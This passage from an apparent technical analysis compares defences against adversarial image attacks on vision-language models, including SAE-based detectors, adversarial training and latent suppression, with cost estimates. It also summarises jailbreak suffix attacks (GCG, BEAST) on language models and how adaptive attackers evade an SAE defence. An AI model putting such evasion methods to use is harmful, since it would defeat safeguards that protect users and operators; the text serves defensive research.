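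Gao and colleagues also trained SAEs on the second-to-last transformer layer and compared each picture's code with that of its corrupted version. Fine-tuning barely changed the distribution of cosine similarities, but the correct class became the leading prediction at an earlier layer. If fine-tuning also had little effect on the similarities for optimised perturbations, a latent-based detector should still work on a robust model. Gorton and Lewis's results on small networks suggest otherwise, because adversarial training made attacked and clean inputs produce similarly sparse patterns.

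### Answering or refusing

A robust model should answer correctly despite the attack, for example by describing an armchair when given a perturbed photograph of one. SAEgis can only flag the photograph, so the operator must decide what to do next.

Refusal is acceptable if the user can send another image or a person can look at the flagged one, but it works badly for a system that has to keep acting. At a false positive rate of 2%, a robot that processes ten camera frames per second and stops at every alarm would stop 12 times a minute if the frames were independent. Neighbouring frames look alike, so false alarms would more likely come in long runs, which could be worse.

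If a service refuses flagged images, attackers can also try to trigger refusals. A detector is supposed to flag every perturbed image, including those that don't fool the VLM. An attacker could perturb the photographs on a public website so that the service refuses them when users submit them. The attacker would not need to know anything about the detector, because SAEgis flags nearly all images perturbed by familiar published attacks. A robust model without a detector cannot be made to refuse images this way, although the same images might still cause wrong answers.

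A detector can alert the operator that someone may be attacking the system. The operator can then keep the image, investigate its source or suspend an account. An adversarially trained model can withstand 99 attempts and fail on the next one without alerting the operator to any of them.

### Computing costs

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* claims minimal overhead but gives no timings. If the SAE reads the projection layer's 2,048-number output, one pass through its encoder takes:

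2,048 × 32,768 ≈ 67 million multiply-adds per image token

A language model with three billion weights performs about three billion multiply-adds per token, so the single-layer detector adds about 2.2% more computation. The three-layer detector adds about 13%, and five-sixths of that added computation comes from the two vision blocks, which produce four times as many vectors as the projection layer.

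The detector monitors only 256 latents per layer, but it has to compute all 32,768 because the TopK rule compares them to find the 64 largest. A ReLU SAE computes each latent independently, so a detector built on one could evaluate only the 256 it monitors, with 1/128 of the computation.

A robust encoder of the same size adds no computation when the model answers, but training it takes more computation than training the SAEs. For Qwen2.5-VL's vision encoder, the standard estimate of 12 times the squared width per layer gives about 630 million weights. A forward pass on 1,024 patches then takes about 0.64 trillion multiply-adds. The table shows the trillions of multiply-adds per training image for adversarial fine-tuning, using ten PGD steps, and for training the three SAEs.

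| Part of the computation | Adversarial fine-tuning | Training three SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 14.8 | 0.64 |
| SAEs | None | 0.62 |
| Total | 14.8 | 1.26 |

Training the SAEs on 500,000 images would take about 6.8 million trillion fewer multiply-adds than adversarial training. The three-layer detector then uses about 0.1 trillion for every image it screens, which would cancel the saving after roughly 66 million images. This estimate ignores attention between patches and differences in how efficiently hardware runs each computation, but it suggests that the detector's computational advantage depends on how many images it screens.

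Both defences need maintenance. If the vision encoder or the projection layer changes, the operator has to retrain the affected SAEs, select new latents and set a new threshold. Updating only the language model doesn't change the detector's inputs. A robust CLIP encoder can be used in many VLMs built on the same version of CLIP, but Qwen2.5-VL has its own vision encoder, which would need separate fine-tuning.

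### Repairing the activation with an SAE

A system could also use an SAE to try to remove the attack. It replaces the activation h with the SAE's reconstruction ĥ and runs the rest of the network on ĥ. If the SAE has learned to represent only clean activations, ĥ might leave out part of the perturbation. This method requires no attacked images, and the user still gets an answer. *FPT-Noise* (2025) mentions CLIPure, which purifies CLIP's latent representation without an SAE before classifying the image.

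Stevinson and colleagues inserted an SAE into one layer of CLIP at a time. Without the SAE, CLIP classified every original image correctly and every attacked image incorrectly. The table shows CLIP's accuracy with and without the SAE.

| Position of the SAE | Original images | Attacked images | Images with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SAE | 100% | 0% | 98% |
| Layer 2 | 99% | 2% | 98% |
| Layer 5 | 99% | 1% | 98% |
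| Layer 8 | 99% | 1% | 98% |
| Layer 11 | 86% | 11% | 85% |

The SAE at layer 11 rescued 11% of the attacked images but spoiled 14% of the original ones. A repair that runs on every image improves overall accuracy only if the share of attacked images, π, satisfies:

π / (1 − π) > accuracy lost on clean images / accuracy gained on attacked images

More than 56% of images would have to be attacked at layer 11, and about 33% at layer 2, based on rounded figures. Neither attack rate is realistic for an ordinary service.

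Stevinson and colleagues did this to check that the SAE preserves both the image and the attack, so that comparisons between latents would be meaningful. They did not intend it as a defence. The poor repair helps detection because it means the sparse code still contains most of what makes the attack work.

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) got better results on language models. They inserted a pretrained SAE into a middle layer of six models and tested two jailbreak attacks that add a suffix to a harmful request. GCG uses gradients to choose a 20-token suffix over 500 steps, and BEAST searches for one without gradients. The median success rate fell from 55% to 19% for GCG and from 19.4% to 9.7% for BEAST.

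The paper is inconsistent about what these medians measure. The main text describes suffixes optimised against the model with the SAE, but a figure caption describes suffixes transferred from the ordinary model. The results for individual models support the main text. When suffixes are optimised against the SAE versions, the median success rate is 9.7% for BEAST, which matches the stated figure exactly, and 20.0% for GCG, which is close to the stated 19%.

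The individual GCG results also show how much the attacker's approach matters. The first column of figures below is for the ordinary model, and the other three are for the model with an SAE.

| Model | Ordinary model, GCG suffix | SAE, no suffix | SAE, suffix from ordinary model | SAE, suffix optimised through the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 53.2% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma 9B | 77.3% | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.1% |
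| Gemma 27B | 74.8% | 33.5% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| LLaMA 8B | 49.5% | 26.1% | 22.5% | 14.2% |
| LLaMA 70B | 43.1% | 10.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2% | 16.1% | 9.6% | 16.1% |

On Gemma 9B, an attacker who knew about the SAE succeeded four times as often as one who reused a suffix from the ordinary model. On both LLaMA models, suffixes optimised through the SAE succeeded less often than no suffix at all. An attacker can always leave the suffix out, so those low success rates reflect a failed search and should not count as robustness. If the attacker uses whichever option works best on each model (a reused suffix, one optimised through the SAE, or none), the median success rate is 25%, compared with 53% for GCG on the ordinary models. The SAE still roughly halves the success rate, but the improvement is smaller than in the headline figures.

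Saiyed and colleagues argue that gradient masking cannot explain their results because gradients pass through the SAE. But gradients can exist and still guide the search badly. On LLaMA 8B, GCG ended with a 31% higher loss when optimizing through the SAE. They also tried 1,500 steps instead of 500, but they report results only for suffixes transferred between the versions of a model with and without the SAE, so it is unclear whether a longer search succeeds directly against the version with the SAE.

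The BEAST result is weaker evidence because the attack is a poor test of any defence. On four of the six ordinary models, the same harmful requests succeeded less often with a BEAST suffix than without one.

Sparser codes blocked more transferred attacks. On Gemma 9B, GCG suffixes from the ordinary model succeeded 0.9% of the time with about 11 active latents per token and 21.2% of the time with 310. In a separate comparison of SAE positions, the success rate rose from 0.9% at layer 5 to 51.4% at layer 35.

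A tighter bottleneck probably also discards more of the ordinary content, but it is unclear how much this reduces the models' usefulness. Saiyed and colleagues report no standard test of the models' general abilities and judge side effects only by responses to harmful requests without a suffix. On LLaMA 8B, the SAE raised the success rate of such requests from 18.8% to 26.1%, so it weakened the model's safeguards. The rate fell on the other five models, which could mean that they refused more reliably or that they had become worse at answering anything.

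### Suppressing selected latents

A defender can try to remove an attack by setting particular SAE latents to zero, rather than by passing the whole activation through the SAE. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* to counter typographic attacks, which put misleading words into an image. If someone writes "tiger" across a photograph of something else, CLIP may classify it as a tiger.

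They added text to pictures from ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet, and looked for latents in CLIP's last layer whose average activation rose by more than a set amount, much as SAEgis does. They then added latents with similar directions, for a total of 495 of the SAE's 49,152 latents to suppress. They compared the method with Defense-Prefix, which protects CLIP by inserting a learned token before each class name. The table gives accuracy on three sets of attacked images.

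| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska et al. |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Suppressed latents | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Suppression lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. By the same break-even rule, it is worthwhile if at least 3% to 15% of images carry misleading text, depending on which test set is most representative. This makes it far more practical than inserting an SAE at layer 11, which is worthwhile only if most images are attacked.

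Joseph and colleagues suppressed latents that recognisably represent written text, which CLIP rarely needs to classify an object. A VLM that has to read signs or documents would lose much more from this suppression. Pixel perturbations may also affect latents that the model needs for ordinary images, so their success does not show that suppressing the SAEgis latents would restore the right answer.

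### Choosing a defence

The best choice depends on how common attacks are and how much each kind of error costs. Suppose a service receives 100,000 images, of which 100 are attacked, and every attack succeeds without a defence. A successful attack costs $500, a false alarm costs $1 for a quick manual check, and a wrong answer to a clean image costs $2. Refusing an attacked image costs nothing.

In an illustrative comparison, a detector flags 2% of clean images. It catches 97% of attacks by people who don't know about it, but only 30% of adaptive attacks, which are designed to evade it. An adversarially trained model answers correctly on 60% of attacked images but makes mistakes on an extra 5% of clean ones. The 2% and 97% are close to the SAEgis results on familiar images and attacks. The other figures are invented.

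The detector's expected cost is 0.02 × 99,900 × $1 for false alarms plus 0.03 × 100 × $500 for missed attacks, or about $3,500. The robust model's expected cost is 0.05 × 99,900 × $2 plus 0.40 × 100 × $500, or about $30,000. The table also includes two combinations, assuming the two defences fail independently.

| Defence | Unaware attackers | Adaptive attackers |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $50,000 |
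| Detector that refuses flagged images | $3,500 | $37,000 |
| Robust model for all images | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Detector in front of a robust model | $12,400 | $25,800 |
| Robust model for flagged images only | $21,100 | $41,200 |

Against attackers unaware of the detector, the detector alone performs best, and adding a robust model makes results worse because the robust model misclassifies some clean images. Against adaptive attackers, the combination performs best. The detector alone outperforms the robust model alone if it catches at least 44% of attacks. Without an adaptive test, an operator cannot tell whether SAEgis would reach that rate.

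If each false alarm costs more than about $14 instead of $1, the robust model becomes cheaper than the detector even against unaware attackers. A false alarm could easily cost that much where a refusal stops a machine or delays a medical decision.

The robust model is harder to justify when attacks are rarer. If only one image in 10,000 is attacked, the expected cost is $5,000 with no defence, about $2,200 with the detector against unaware attackers and about $12,000 with the robust model, because the robust model's extra mistakes on clean images cost more than the attacks it prevents.

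Services that cannot refuse to answer could use the compromise in the last row of the first-column results, where the ordinary model answers most images and a robust model answers only the flagged ones. The robust model's extra mistakes on clean images are then limited to the 2% that the detector wrongly flags, or about 100 images instead of 5,000. An attack that escapes detection still reaches the unprotected model, so this arrangement does badly against adaptive attackers.

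Combining the defences could also cover a wider range of perturbation sizes. The robust encoders described above are meant to withstand perturbations of about 1/255 or 2/255, while larger perturbations may be easier to detect. To defeat both defences, an attacker would need a perturbation strong enough to fool the robust model but subtle enough to stay below the detector's threshold.

Detection and adversarial training may not fail independently, because an attack that avoids unusual activations might be difficult for both. The detector would also have to work on the adversarially trained encoder, which means training new SAEs and checking that the attack signal is still there. An operator could avoid this by keeping the original encoder for detection and using the robust one for answers. For a 448-pixel image, the second encoder would add about 0.64 trillion multiply-adds, nearly as much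 as the three-billion-weight language model uses to process the image tokens.
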